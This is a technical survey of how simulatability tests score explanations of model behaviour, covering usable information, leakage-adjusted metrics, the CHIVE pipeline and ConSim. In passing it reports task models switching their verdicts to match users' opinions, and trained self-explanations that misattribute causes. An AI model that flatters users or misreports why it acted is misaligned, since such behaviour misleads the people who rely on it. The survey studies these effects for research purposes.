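The theory represents a reader by a set of predictors, $\mathcal{V}$, that the reader is able to use. A predictor $f$ takes some information $x$, or none at all, and gives a probability for each possible output. Write $f[x](y)$ for the probability of output $y$. The predictive entropy is the average surprise of the best predictor in the set:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big]$$

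A reader's average log loss is zero if the reader is always certain and right, and one bit if the reader can only guess between two outputs, giving each a probability of one half.

In a simulation test, the reader already has the input, so what matters is how much the explanation $E$ adds to it. *Conditional probing* (2021) supplies the formula, in work on what a network's internal representations add to a baseline:

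$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(E \to Y \mid X) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X, E)$$

Here $X$ is everything the baseline simulator sees. This measure is similar to the simulatability gain, but it scores probabilities instead of right and wrong answers, and it uses the best predictor in a set instead of one actual simulator.

Suppose a task model approves half of all loan applications, and two readers can't work out its decisions from the applications alone. Each decision comes with a one-word message, either "same" or "opposite". One reader has a code book that lists "approve" or "reject", chosen by coin toss, for each application number. "Same" means the model's decision matches the entry in the code book.

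Without the message, each reader has one bit of uncertainty, because the entries are unrelated to the decisions. With it, the reader who has the code book knows every decision, and so gains 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The other reader finds "same" beside approvals and rejections equally often, and so gains 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

A third reader has the code book and can also calculate the task model's decisions. This reader has no uncertainty before reading the message, so the gain is zero again. Xu and colleagues prove that adding predictors to a set never raises its entropy, so a more capable reader predicts at least as well. But the gain from the message rose from zero to one bit and then fell back to zero as the readers became more capable.

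If a task model always gives the same output for the same input, an unlimited reader is in the third reader's position, because the set of all possible predictors includes the task model itself. No explanation could add anything for that reader, so explanations of such a model are useful only because readers are limited.

The example also shows why the formula has to be conditional. Neither the message nor the application alone helps the reader with the code book predict the decision, but the message and the application number together determine it every time. Measuring the message and the application separately and subtracting would therefore give zero.

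Rewriting a message can also change its value. If the message were rewritten as "approve" or "reject", the reader without the code book would gain one bit too. Processing a message can't increase its Shannon information, but Xu and colleagues show that it can increase usable information. Their main example is decryption. A faithful explanation in a format the simulator can't read might therefore score zero until someone translates it.

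The rewritten message is an example of label leakage, and usable information doesn't distinguish leakage from a real explanation. *REV* (2022) adapts the conditional measure to written explanations so that it penalises those that predict the output but add nothing about why it is right.

### Readers who can be misled

Usable information can never be negative, because Xu and colleagues require every set of predictors to include some that ignore the side information, a condition they call optional ignorance. For the conditional version of usable information, the set must include predictors that use the input but ignore the explanation. If the best predictor in the set is one of these, the explanation provides zero usable information.

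An actual simulator is a single predictor that doesn't know in advance which explanations to ignore. Suppose the reader without the code book assumes that "same" means approval and "opposite" means rejection, and is 90 per cent confident each time. Half of these predictions are right, with a surprise of 0.15 bits, and half are wrong, with a surprise of 3.32 bits. The average is 1.74 bits, about 0.74 more than without the message. The reader's accuracy is still 50 per cent, so the simulatability gain would be zero and would not reflect this harm.

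An explanation can make even the best predictor in a set do worse on individual cases. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) defines a value for each case and points out that it can be negative even when the average isn't. If an explanation lowers a simulator's probability for the correct output from 0.8 to 0.6, its value in that case is $\log_2(0.6/0.8) = -0.42$ bits, although the simulator still predicts correctly.

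The theory fits trained simulators better than prompted ones, because training searches for the best predictor the simulator can represent. A person or a prompted model that reads an explanation once does no such search. But a trained simulator still has only a limited sample to learn from. Xu and colleagues show how far an estimate from a sample can differ from the true value, and warn that a very flexible set of predictors may overfit.

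### Baseline, ability and trust

A simple formula separates the reasons why the gain of a real simulator varies. Let $b$ be its baseline accuracy. After reading the explanations, it corrects a share $r$ of its wrong predictions and spoils a share $h$ of its right ones. The simulatability gain is then

$$G = (1-b)\,r - b\,h$$

These hypothetical simulators differ from the first in one respect each:

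| Simulator | Baseline | Wrong predictions corrected | Right predictions spoiled | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 60% | 30% | 5% | +9.0 points |
| Higher baseline | 90% | 30% | 5% | −1.5 points |
| Less able to apply explanations | 60% | 10% | 5% | +1.0 point |
| More trusting of wrong ones | 60% | 30% | 25% | −3.0 points |

The simulator with the higher baseline corrects and spoils predictions at the same rates as the reference case, but it has few errors to correct and many right answers to spoil. At these rates, the gain is negative once the baseline exceeds $r/(r+h)$, or 86 per cent. A negative gain for a strong simulator therefore doesn't show that the explanations misled it at a higher rate than they would a weak one.

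Correcting a simulator's error requires a relevant explanation and the ability to apply it to the new case. A simulator may lack that ability, so a low baseline doesn't guarantee a large gain. In the experiments by Poché and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B even did worse with explanations than without them. Changing a right answer to a wrong one usually takes a misleading explanation and a simulator that believes it. Ability matters here too, since a simulator that can't follow an explanation can't be misled by it. Strong belief projection could make a simulator resist both good and bad explanations.

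### How CHIVE finds behaviors and labels claims

The best evidence of a change of sign comes from *Would this change your answer?*, which introduces a pipeline called CHIVE for finding and explaining unexpected behavior in language models. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a short computer program that contained this function:

`randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min`

In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma wrote that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it can return anything up to 11. When the pipeline renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, Gemma made this mistake in only 1 of 30. Removing the rest of the program made little difference. The likely cause was therefore the misleading names rather than the surrounding code.

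The pipeline finds such cases in four steps:

1. The task model answers each prompt 30 times. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviors that occur at least 30 per cent of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behavior in a single response, and this question stays the same for the rest of the investigation.
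3. An agent tests possible causes in about 10 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behavior now occurs.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and weakly supported investigations drop out.

Each investigation yields up to four claims for a simulator to assess. Each claim is that a particular edit would change the frequency of the behavior by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The researchers dropped the cases in between because sampling noise could easily push them to either side of the 30-point threshold. With 30 responses in each condition, a measured change can have a standard error of about 13 points.

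The labels come from rerunning the task model, so they don't depend on the investigator's explanation being right. The false claims are also hard to dismiss, because each describes an edit the investigator thought worth trying. For Gemma-3-27B, 4,714 prompts led to 1,408 investigations and 4,433 claims. The researchers removed claims with vague causes, results they couldn't reproduce, or edits that changed several things at once, and they balanced the true and false claims. This left 1,294 claims for the main tests.

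### Trained explanations with weak and strong simulators

The test of self-explanations used two task models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. Each simulator read a transcript and judged claims about it, with and without the task model's explanation of its own behavior. Before training, neither task model's explanations helped any of the five simulators.

The researchers then trained the task models to reproduce CHIVE's investigation reports, using 21,780 reports for the smaller model and 33,922 for the larger one. Each report lists the causes of a behavior, the edits that support each cause, the measured effects of those edits, and the hypotheses that failed. The models learned to write explanations in this form about new transcripts, but they had to supply the experimental results without running the experiments.

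These explanations helped Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B but hurt Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.6-27B both have 27 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't determine whether the explanations help or hurt.

Separate evidence suggests that the explanations were often wrong. In another test, users gave their opinion of who was at fault in a personal dispute, and the task model sometimes changed its verdict to match. The trained Qwen3-8B attributed the verdict to the user's opinion in 84 per cent of the cases where the opinion had changed it, and in 82 per cent of those where it hadn't. The larger model did better, at 61 and 31 per cent. Its explanations were somewhat informative in that test, but on CHIVE's claims they too made the strong simulators' predictions worse.

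Explanations of middling quality could produce this pattern even if every simulator trusted them equally. Suppose an explanation points to the right prediction in a share $a$ of cases, and a simulator follows it in a share $t$ of cases, chosen without regard to whether it is right. The gain is

$$G = (1-t)\,b + t\,a - b = t\,(a-b)$$

If $a$ is 65 per cent and simulators follow half of the explanations, a simulator with a baseline of 55 per cent gains five points and one with a baseline of 75 per cent loses five. The explanations help simulators whose baseline is below $a$ and hurt those whose baseline is above it.

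According to the paper, wrong explanations can mislead the strong simulators because these simulators are more capable. That may be right, but in the simple model, a simulator can be misled just by failing to recognise which explanations to reject. Counting corrected and spoiled predictions separately for each simulator would help distinguish these accounts.

The paper also suggests that its scores may understate what the task models learned. The transcripts are long and often have several plausible causes, so an explanation may be mostly correct without covering the particular edit in a claim. A weak simulator may also fail to apply the explanation. Mayne and colleagues found that even their strong simulators gained from explanations. Their task models mostly judged short records with a few named features, where an explanation is more likely to mention the feature that changes.

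### Interpretability tools and three strong simulators

The researchers also used CHIVE's claims to test three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activation at a chosen word or word fragment.
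- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into features, each with a short label.

Simulators could call a tool up to five times for each claim. They couldn't edit the prompt or the activations, because that would be running the experiment instead of predicting its result.

The measure was AUROC, the probability that the simulator rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect simulator scores 1. The table shows the results for the 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

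| Information | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.814 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.812 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the simulators. Changing the number of tool calls or the amount of text they returned made no significant difference for Opus 4.8, and neither did having another model, Claude Fable 5, search overnight for better prompts and settings. Using all 4,433 claims gave the same result.

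Opus 4.8's scores stayed nearly constant, but many of its answers changed. With the natural-language autoencoder, it became more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on claims where the edit mattered and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on claims where it didn't. The reported percentages imply that the tool corrected about 70 wrong answers and made about 100 correct ones wrong. A shift like this barely affects AUROC, which depends on how a simulator ranks the claims, not on how readily it answers "yes".

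An example from an earlier run of the test shows how the autoencoder could make the simulator's prediction worse. A user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, the video-streaming site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. From the transcript, the simulator gave a 56 per cent chance that changing the default would matter, and it did. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the simulator concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity and lowered its estimate to 32 per cent.

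The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that an edit changed and the behavior, but almost never a causal link between them. They stated the cause explicitly for only three of the 479 claims where the edit did matter. Weaker clues were more common, appearing for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones. These clues alone predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.60. Predictions from the transcript scored 0.77 on the same claims, and adding the clues improved that by only 0.001. The descriptions therefore contained usable information about the outcome, but the transcript already provided nearly all of it.

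This may also be why all three kinds of tool did better in earlier tests. In those tests, researchers had trained a hidden quirk into a model, and the tools could reveal content that was absent from the prompt. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is usually a feature of the prompt, which the simulator can see without a tool.

Gemini-3.1-Pro's fall from 0.793 to 0.654 is harder to explain. Its baseline was close to those of the other two simulators, so a difference in baseline can't account for the fall. It would have kept its original score if it had ignored the tool, as optional ignorance guarantees for the predictors in the theory. It may have relied too heavily on the descriptions, or had trouble finding the relevant ones among many others. But each simulator chose which parts of the transcript to inspect, so Gemini may have read different descriptions from the others. Giving all three simulators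 the same descriptions would show whether the difference lies in what they read or in how they used it.

### People and language models reading the same explanations

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* compares people with two language models as simulators, the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1. The task models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B, answered StrategyQA questions and gave either a chain of thought or a post-hoc explanation. The simulators then predicted the task models' answers to follow-up questions, first without the explanation and then with it.

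Hong and Roth used seven sets of follow-up questions. Three language models wrote one set each. For the other four, Hong and Roth added a supporting fact, replaced a term with a synonym or a broader term, changed the strength of a word such as "all" or "probably", or imagined different circumstances. An example of the last kind is whether an uninsured person would still be more likely to decline a CT scan if scans were free for everyone.

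Averaged over task models and question types, the weaker language model gained about 30 points from chains of thought and 32 from post-hoc explanations, while the stronger one gained 15 and 16. The human simulators were 28 students, most of whom used language models frequently, who predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-ups on 50 questions. Explanations raised their accuracy by two points, from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent.

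Much of this difference comes from the rules. The language models could decline to guess, which counted as an error. People had to choose "yes" or "no" and could express doubt only in a separate confidence rating. The table shows the effect for GPT-4's chains of thought and the follow-up questions it wrote. The last row assumes a coin toss for each question the simulator declined.

| | Weaker, without | Weaker, with | Stronger, without | Stronger, with |
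|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 56.6% | 91.4% | 76.8% | 91.9% |
| Accuracy on those attempted | 84.3% | 88.2% | 86.0% | 88.1% |
| Overall accuracy | 47.6% | 80.7% | 66.0% | 80.9% |
| Accuracy with coin tosses | 69.3% | 85.0% | 77.6% | 85.0% |

The two simulators were almost equally accurate with explanations, but the weaker one gained more because it had declined more questions without them. If coin tosses replaced the declined answers, its gain would fall from 33 to 16 points and the stronger one's from 15 to 7. Across all seven question types, the average gain from GPT-4's chains of thought would fall from about 30 to 13 points for the weaker simulator and from 16 to 7 for the stronger one. The figures for post-hoc explanations are less reliable, because in one condition the stronger simulator reportedly answered 56.1 per cent of the questions correctly but attempted only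 52.8 per cent.

The adjusted gains are still larger than the human gain, but the human result is imprecise. The human gain of two points is about 14 more correct answers out of 700. If the two rounds were independent, the standard error would be about 2.6 points, so people may have gained nothing or as much as several points. Their confidence rose much more clearly, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations made both people and language models more willing to commit to an answer, but there is good evidence of better predictions only for the language models.

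People's accuracy also depended heavily on the type of question:

| Follow-up question | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Different circumstances | 36% | 40% |
| Added fact | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced term | 76% | 80% |
| Changed strength | 82% | 84% |

The last three types change the question least. Across the dataset, the task models kept their original answer on 60 to 65 per cent of these questions, compared with about half for the other types, so many participants could do well by expecting the same answer again. Participants did worse than chance on questions about different circumstances. The instructions had suggested that opposite conditions would typically lead to the opposite answer, and some participants may have relied on that too much.

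Participants also wrote down their reasons. One couldn't predict whether GPT-4 would answer that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800, because the explanation relied on all conditions being met and the follow-up question changed one of them. Another read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, inferred that GPT-4 would answer that police work is dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. Some already had the right answer and found that the explanation only confirmed it.

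Explanations can correct opposite biases in different tests. With GPT-4's post-hoc explanations and follow-up questions, both language models became about 30 points less likely to repeat GPT-4's first answer when that answer was factually wrong. In Mayne and colleagues' experiments, simulators predicted too many changes, and explanations led them to predict fewer.

The two language models were poor substitutes for people in this study. The weaker one made the same prediction as the human participants on 60 per cent of the questions without explanations and 59 per cent with them. The stronger one averaged 57 per cent in both conditions. Random "yes" or "no" guesses would agree half the time. Although the stronger model's average did not change, with explanations its agreement with people rose from 34 to 60 per cent on questions about different circumstances and fell from 66 to 48 per cent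 on those with an added fact.

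## Gains from solving the task or reading off the answer

Suppose a classifier sorts short biographies by profession, and a simulator must predict its output for a biography that mentions root canals. The simulator might predict "dentist" from its own knowledge of what dentists do, or from an explanation which states that the classifier identified a dentist. Either way, the simulator would probably be right without learning anything about how the classifier works, for example that it relies on the letters "D.D.S." or misclassifies female surgeons as nurses.

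A simulator that relies on its own knowledge of dentists is solving the task itself, while one that repeats the answer in the explanation benefits from label leakage. Solving the task raises accuracy both with and without explanations, so it largely cancels out of the simulatability gain, but it leaves little room for a good explanation to improve predictions. Leakage inflates the gain because it raises accuracy only when the simulator has the explanation.

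Scoring the simulator's predictions against the correct answers, instead of the task model's outputs, directly rewards solving the task. An explanation gets credit for helping the simulator find the right answer, even if the task model gave a different one. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) scores predictions this way because noise in its experiments often made the task models' outputs impossible to simulate.

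### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase and colleagues designed leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) to deal with both shortcuts. Their causal diagram has three arrows leading to a correct prediction. The first comes from the input, which may be enough for the simulator to guess the output. The second comes from any part of the explanation that restates the output. The third comes from the rest of the explanation's content, and this is the effect they want to measure.

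They control for the input by subtracting the usual baseline. To control for restatement, they give the simulator the explanation without the input. If it still predicts the task model's output, the explanation counts as leaking. For item $i$, let $c_i(x,e)$ be 1 if the simulator predicts the output from the input and explanation together, and 0 otherwise. Define $c_i(x)$ and $c_i(e)$ in the same way for the input alone and the explanation alone. The leakage indicator is $k_i = c_i(e)$, and the score is

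$$\mathrm{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\big[c_i(x,e) - c_i(x)\big] \qquad\qquad \mathrm{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{LAS}_0 + \mathrm{LAS}_1\big)$$

where $n_1$ is the number of leaking items and $n_0$ the number of non-leaking ones. The two groups count equally, however many items each contains.

In this invented example, two methods each explain 100 outputs.

| Method | Group | Items | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations | Gain within group |
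|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Leaking | 90 | 63 | 90 | +30 points |
| A | Non-leaking | 10 | 7 | 3 | −40 points |
| B | Leaking | 50 | 35 | 43 | +16 points |
| B | Non-leaking | 50 | 35 | 40 | +10 points |

Method A raises the simulator's accuracy from 70 to 93 per cent, a gain of 23 points. Its LAS is (30 − 40)/2 = −5, because its explanations mislead the simulator when they don't give away the answer. Method B gains only 13 points, but its LAS is also 13, so it ranks below Method A on raw gain and above it on LAS.

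Method A's ten non-leaking items determine half of its score. If the simulator had predicted two more of them correctly, Method A's LAS would have been +5 instead of −5.

LAS limits the influence of leakage but doesn't remove it. Within the leaking group, it compares the simulator's accuracy with and without an explanation that reveals the answer, so an explanation that only restates the output can get the full gain in that group. Measuring what the rest of the explanation contributes would require a baseline in which the simulator is given the leaked answer, but then it would have nothing left to predict.

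The indicator also counts lucky guesses as leaks, so with three possible answers, an explanation with no relevant content would count as leaking about a third of the time. To check whether a finer measure would change their results, Hase and colleagues divided explanations into as many as 100 groups by the simulator's confidence. The scores typically changed by less than a point.

### Results with a T5 simulator

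The simulator, T5-Base, has 220 million parameters. Randomly dropping the input or the explanation during training was essential. Without this step, the simulator relied so heavily on explanations that it predicted worse from the input alone than a model trained only on inputs. That would have made the baseline too low and overstated the gain from explanations.

One dataset, CommonsenseQA, has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The other, SNLI, has pairs of sentences, and the task is to say whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. People had written explanations of the correct answers for both. The researchers also trained four kinds of task model to explain themselves:

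- The first kind learns to answer and to explain, but writes its explanation without seeing its answer.
- A variant of that model sees its answer before explaining it.
- In a two-stage system, one model writes an explanation and another uses it to choose an answer.
- A different two-stage system writes an explanation for every possible answer before choosing one.

The table shows the simulator's accuracy with explanations, and the LAS in percentage points with 95 per cent confidence intervals. For the human explanations, the simulator had to predict the human answers.

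| Source of explanations | SNLI accuracy | SNLI LAS | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4% | 4.3 ± 2.0 | 90.1% | 14.7 ± 3.8 |
| One model, answer not shown | 93.7% | −15.8 ± 1.8 | 81.1% | −7.1 ± 3.6 |
| One model, answer shown | 99.97% | 4.3 ± 4.1 | 92.3% | −1.3 ± 4.0 |
| Two stages, one explanation | 93.9% | 0.6 ± 0.9 | 82.2% | 3.8 ± 1.8 |
| Two stages, one per answer | 99.8% | 6.7 ± 4.5 | 88.5% | 10.3 ± 3.4 |

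On CommonsenseQA, the single model that saw its answer produced the highest accuracy, higher even than the human explanations, but its LAS was about zero. Hase and colleagues found that LAS and accuracy were uncorrelated, which they attribute to the strong effect of leakage on accuracy.

They also tried training task models to write explanations that helped the simulator, with a penalty for leakage. For the model that saw its answer, leakage on CommonsenseQA fell from 86 to 75 per cent. But only one of the four changes in LAS from the more stable training method was statistically significant.

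These task models are long obsolete, and the scores weren't stable even at the time. When the researchers retrained everything from two other random starting points, the −1.3 on CommonsenseQA became 0.3 and 6.3. When they used RoBERTa-Large instead of T5-Base as the simulator, the score for the human explanations on SNLI fell from 4.3 to −1.1, with an interval of ±2.7.

To compare T5 with human simulators, three of the researchers made 1,800 predictions about 600 items. In 78 per cent of cases, they agreed with T5 on whether an explanation leaked, and the rank correlation was 0.53. Most disagreements were over explanations that leaked for the humans but not for T5.

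T5 and humans agreed less on whether an explanation helped, with a correlation of 0.29. Of the 159 items where the explanation corrected T5's prediction, it corrected the human's in only 50. In most of the others, the explanation made no difference to the human's prediction, often because the human had already predicted correctly from the input alone. Explanations that made T5's prediction wrong usually didn't have that effect on the human's. T5 therefore gained partly from information a person already had. *FRAME* (2022) concludes more generally that whether the simulator is a language model or a person determines which property of an explanation the test measures.

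Asking people to rate explanations wouldn't have solved the leakage problem. Crowdworkers' ratings were almost unrelated to whether an explanation improved T5's prediction. The best predictor of a high rating was whether T5 could predict the answer from the explanation alone.

### When a good explanation gives away the answer

A good explanation can reveal the model's output. "The model rejected the application because the income was below its threshold of £30,000" gives the reader both the decision and a rule that applies to other applicants. Hase and colleagues agree that this leakage doesn't make an explanation bad, so they put leaking explanations in a separate group instead of discarding them. They estimate that human explanations leak about 85 per cent of the time on CommonsenseQA and 97 per cent on SNLI.

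However, if 97 per cent of explanations leak, the other 3 per cent, an unusual set, provide half of the score, and each counts about 32 times as much as a leaking one. In one non-leaking case from CommonsenseQA, the question was when people buy more products, and the answer was "economic boom". The human explanation, "being able to use", was one of the wrong options and led T5 to change a correct prediction.

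In the leaking group, the indicator can't distinguish the loan explanation from "the model rejected the application". In one SNLI example, the first sentence says that a man of the cloth puts a black substance on another man's forehead, and the second says that the men are at church. The correct label is "neutral", meaning that the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second. The human explanation, "You can not infer they are at church", only paraphrases the label, but it still corrected the predictions of both T5 and the human simulator.

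Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *RORA* that an explanation should support the answer through some mechanism, such as a chain of reasoning, rather than by repeating it. They tested several measures on StrategyQA, which supplies supporting facts for each question. For the question of whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the facts are that he is a person, that horses are bigger than people and that people can ride horses. They compared such facts with a sentence that turns the question and answer into a statement, and with the bare statement "The answer is True."

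| Measure | Facts | Facts and answer | Question restated as a statement | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAS | 0.024 | Undefined | 0.131 | Undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) scored restatements of the answer more than five times as high as the facts. It was undefined when every explanation leaked the answer, because the non-leaking group was empty. *REV*, which is designed to discount restatements, also ranked the bare answer above the facts.

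RORA, the alternative that Jiang and colleagues propose, first trains a small classifier to predict the answer from the explanation alone and marks the words the classifier relies on. A language model then rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, and a simulator trains on all the versions, with a penalty for using anything that changes between them. The score is the improvement in the simulator's log probability for the correct answer. Adding "The answer is True" to the facts barely changed the score.

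RORA answers the objection better than LAS does, since facts that imply the answer can still score well. But the boundary between leakage and legitimate content depends on what a small classifier can detect. Jiang and colleagues deliberately chose a weak one so that it would pick up shortcuts and miss reasoning. A stronger classifier might also detect the reasoning and mark it as leakage. Because the simulator predicts the dataset's answers, RORA measures how well an explanation supports the correct answer, but does not test whether the explanation describes any model.

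### ConSim and hidden class names

Like ALMANACS, *ConSim* prevents the most direct form of leakage by giving no explanations of the tested inputs. It evaluates explanations based on concepts found in the task model's activations. The usual description of a concept is the five words that activate it most. The test has three phases:

1. In the initial phase, the simulator reads a description of the task. It may also read a global explanation, which lists the concepts that matter most for each class.
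2. In the learning phase, it sees example texts with the task model's predictions, and possibly the concepts that contributed to each prediction.
3. In the evaluation phase, it predicts the task model's output on new texts without explanations.

In a simplified example, Poché and colleagues use the classes nurse, physician and surgeon. The global explanation links "surgeon" to healthcare, hospital and surgery. The simulator then receives an example in which the task model labelled a text about scalpel skills "surgeon", with the surgery concept contributing. It has to predict the task model's label for "Dr. Jones works at the hospital."

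Each run used 40 texts, half for learning and half for evaluation. The task model had misclassified 20 of the 40, the same balance of right and wrong outputs that Hase and Bansal used. GPT-4o-mini was the main simulator, and its runs cost about $7 in total.

Poché and colleagues found no difference between prompts with and without explanations when the prompts used the real class names. They suspected that GPT-4o-mini was classifying the texts itself and ignoring the concepts. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it began, "You are a classifier. For each sample, you have to predict the class."

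They therefore ran a second version with neutral labels, in which "surgeon" became "Class_0", so recognising a surgeon's biography would no longer reveal the label. Explanations clearly improved GPT-4o-mini's predictions in this version, and some ways of extracting concepts did much better than others. Non-negative matrix factorization, which describes activations as sums of parts, ranked first overall. Two older techniques, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, ranked below no explanation. Two Gemini models gave similar rankings, although the researchers acknowledge they have no proof that people would.

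### How much a simulator can predict from class names

In September 2026, Poché and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer simulators and more kinds of explanation. The task models were existing classifiers for six datasets covering film reviews, news, biographies and emotions. Besides concepts, they tested LIME word weights and rationales, which are justifications in ordinary language. The simulators were Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B, all small open models.

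Simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets even when the prompt contained only the task description and the visible class names, although half of the task model's predictions were wrong.

To score that well, a simulator must match many of the task model's mistakes. Let $a$ be its rate of agreement with the task model's correct predictions and $w$ its rate of agreement with the wrong ones. On a balanced sample, a score of at least 0.7 means that

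$$0.5\,a + 0.5\,w \geq 0.7, \quad\text{so}\quad w \geq 1.4 - a$$

Since $a$ can't exceed 1, $w$ must be at least 0.4. If the simulator agrees with only 90 per cent of the correct predictions, it must match at least half of the errors.

The simulator can do this without any information about the task model, probably because some texts lead both to the same wrong answer. Any classifier might mistake a biography of a surgeon who now teaches for a professor's, and some of the dataset's labels may be wrong. Balancing the task model's right and wrong predictions prevents a simulator from doing well by always giving the official answer, but a simulator that makes the same mistakes as the task model can still do well.

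On IMDB, a set of film reviews, the simulators shared few of the task model's mistakes. Given only the class names, their predictions matched the correct labels over 90 per cent of the time. Whichever prompt they received, they agreed with the task model on 45 to 53 per cent of reviews, about the rate expected from a simulator that ignored the task model. Seeing examples of the task model's errors, with or without explanations, did not help the simulators predict more of its errors.

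Across all the datasets, Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4 gave the same prediction about 85 per cent of the time, but on average each matched the task model on only about two-thirds of the texts. If only the task model's outputs connected their predictions, they would have agreed about half the time. They therefore seem to share a good deal that didn't come from the task model, most likely similar knowledge of the task.

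For these three simulators, concepts generally added one to three points to the matching baseline. LIME produced a statistically significant gain only for Qwen, and rationales did not reliably help any of them. A language model separate from the classifier wrote the rationales, so they may describe the text well without containing any information about the classifier.

Llama-3.1-8B, the exception, did worse with every kind of explanation, and four of the five differences were statistically significant. It did best when it saw examples of the task model's predictions without explanations, so it may have had trouble with the extra material.

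The clearest gains came on GoEmotions, where simulators had to separate anger from annoyance and neutral comments, or admiration from approval and caring. These categories overlap, so knowing what the words mean isn't enough to predict how a particular classifier will use them. Baselines were also lower, which left more room for improvement. Both facts fit the view that simulators rely on their task prior when a task is easy and benefit from explanations when it is hard.

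### Why small gains don't prove that explanations go unused

Poché and colleagues' interpretation, which they call the shortcut hypothesis, is that task priors mainly determine the simulator's predictions and explanations change them only slightly. A small gain could mean that the simulator ignored useful explanations, or that it took them into account but they contained little new information. The researchers say their results don't show that explanations go unused.

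The figures for individual predictions support this caution. Switching from one prompt type to another changed 10 to 23 per cent of the predictions. Gains of one to three points are much smaller, so many of the changes must have cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another. Some changes may have come from the explanations, and others from differences in length, format or the examples provided.

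Comparing two concept methods gives better evidence that the content mattered little. On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, a sparse autoencoder linked "dentist" to words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Singular value decomposition gave "Scholarship", "Ph.D.", "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against "dentist". Qwen's average score was 0.712 with either method. The dental words are much more relevant, but a simulator that can already recognize a dentist's biography doesn't need them.

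To keep Qwen from solving the task itself, Poché and colleagues tried a prompt that told it to reproduce another classifier's output even when it disagreed, but this generally lowered its scores. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a more specific warning, telling the simulator that predicting the correct answer won't work because the task model makes mistakes. That simulator also reasons before it answers and sees the task model's explanation of a related question, so it has more to base its prediction on than Qwen had. Telling a simulator to imitate a classifier helps little if it can't predict where the classifier will make mistakes.

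### An explanation that only names the class

Hiding the class names stops the simulator from turning its own classification directly into an answer, but an explanation can reveal which name belongs to which label. Poché and colleagues demonstrated this with a baseline they call classes-as-concepts, whose only concepts are the class names. It explains "Class_0" with the word "surgeon" and contains nothing about how the task model recognises surgeons.

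With hidden names, the class-naming baseline beat every real method. Qwen scored 13.8 points higher with it than without explanations, and 2.2 points higher than with the best real method, the sparse autoencoder, whose gain was therefore about 11.6 points. With visible names, the baseline changed the score by only 0.2 points, because the simulator already had that information.

The simulator probably used both shortcuts. It learned from the explanation what each label meant, then classified the texts itself. The examples alone didn't reliably show what the labels meant, because the task model had misclassified about half of them.

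Real concepts can reveal the labels in the same way. In a prompt that Poché and colleagues printed in 2025, the winning method described one concept with "attorneys", "attorney", "lawyers", "lawyer" and "counsel", and another with "nurses", "nurse" and "nursing". Replacing "attorney" with a number in the list of classes would do little to hide the first concept's class. Removing class names from the explanations wouldn't be enough either, since "teeth" and "dentistry" would still identify dentists.

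The ranking from the hidden-name test may therefore show which methods produce the most recognisable names for the classes. The real methods did not necessarily gain only by naming the classes. The sparse autoencoder's concepts may also have conveyed something about the classifier, but their gain was smaller than the class-naming baseline's, so it is not evidence that they did.

### Making the shortcuts visible

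Poché and colleagues recommend including this baseline, or a similar one, whenever a test hides the class names. A real method would have to beat it to show anything beyond leakage. They also recommend using enough random samples for stable estimates and reporting effect sizes as well as statistical significance.

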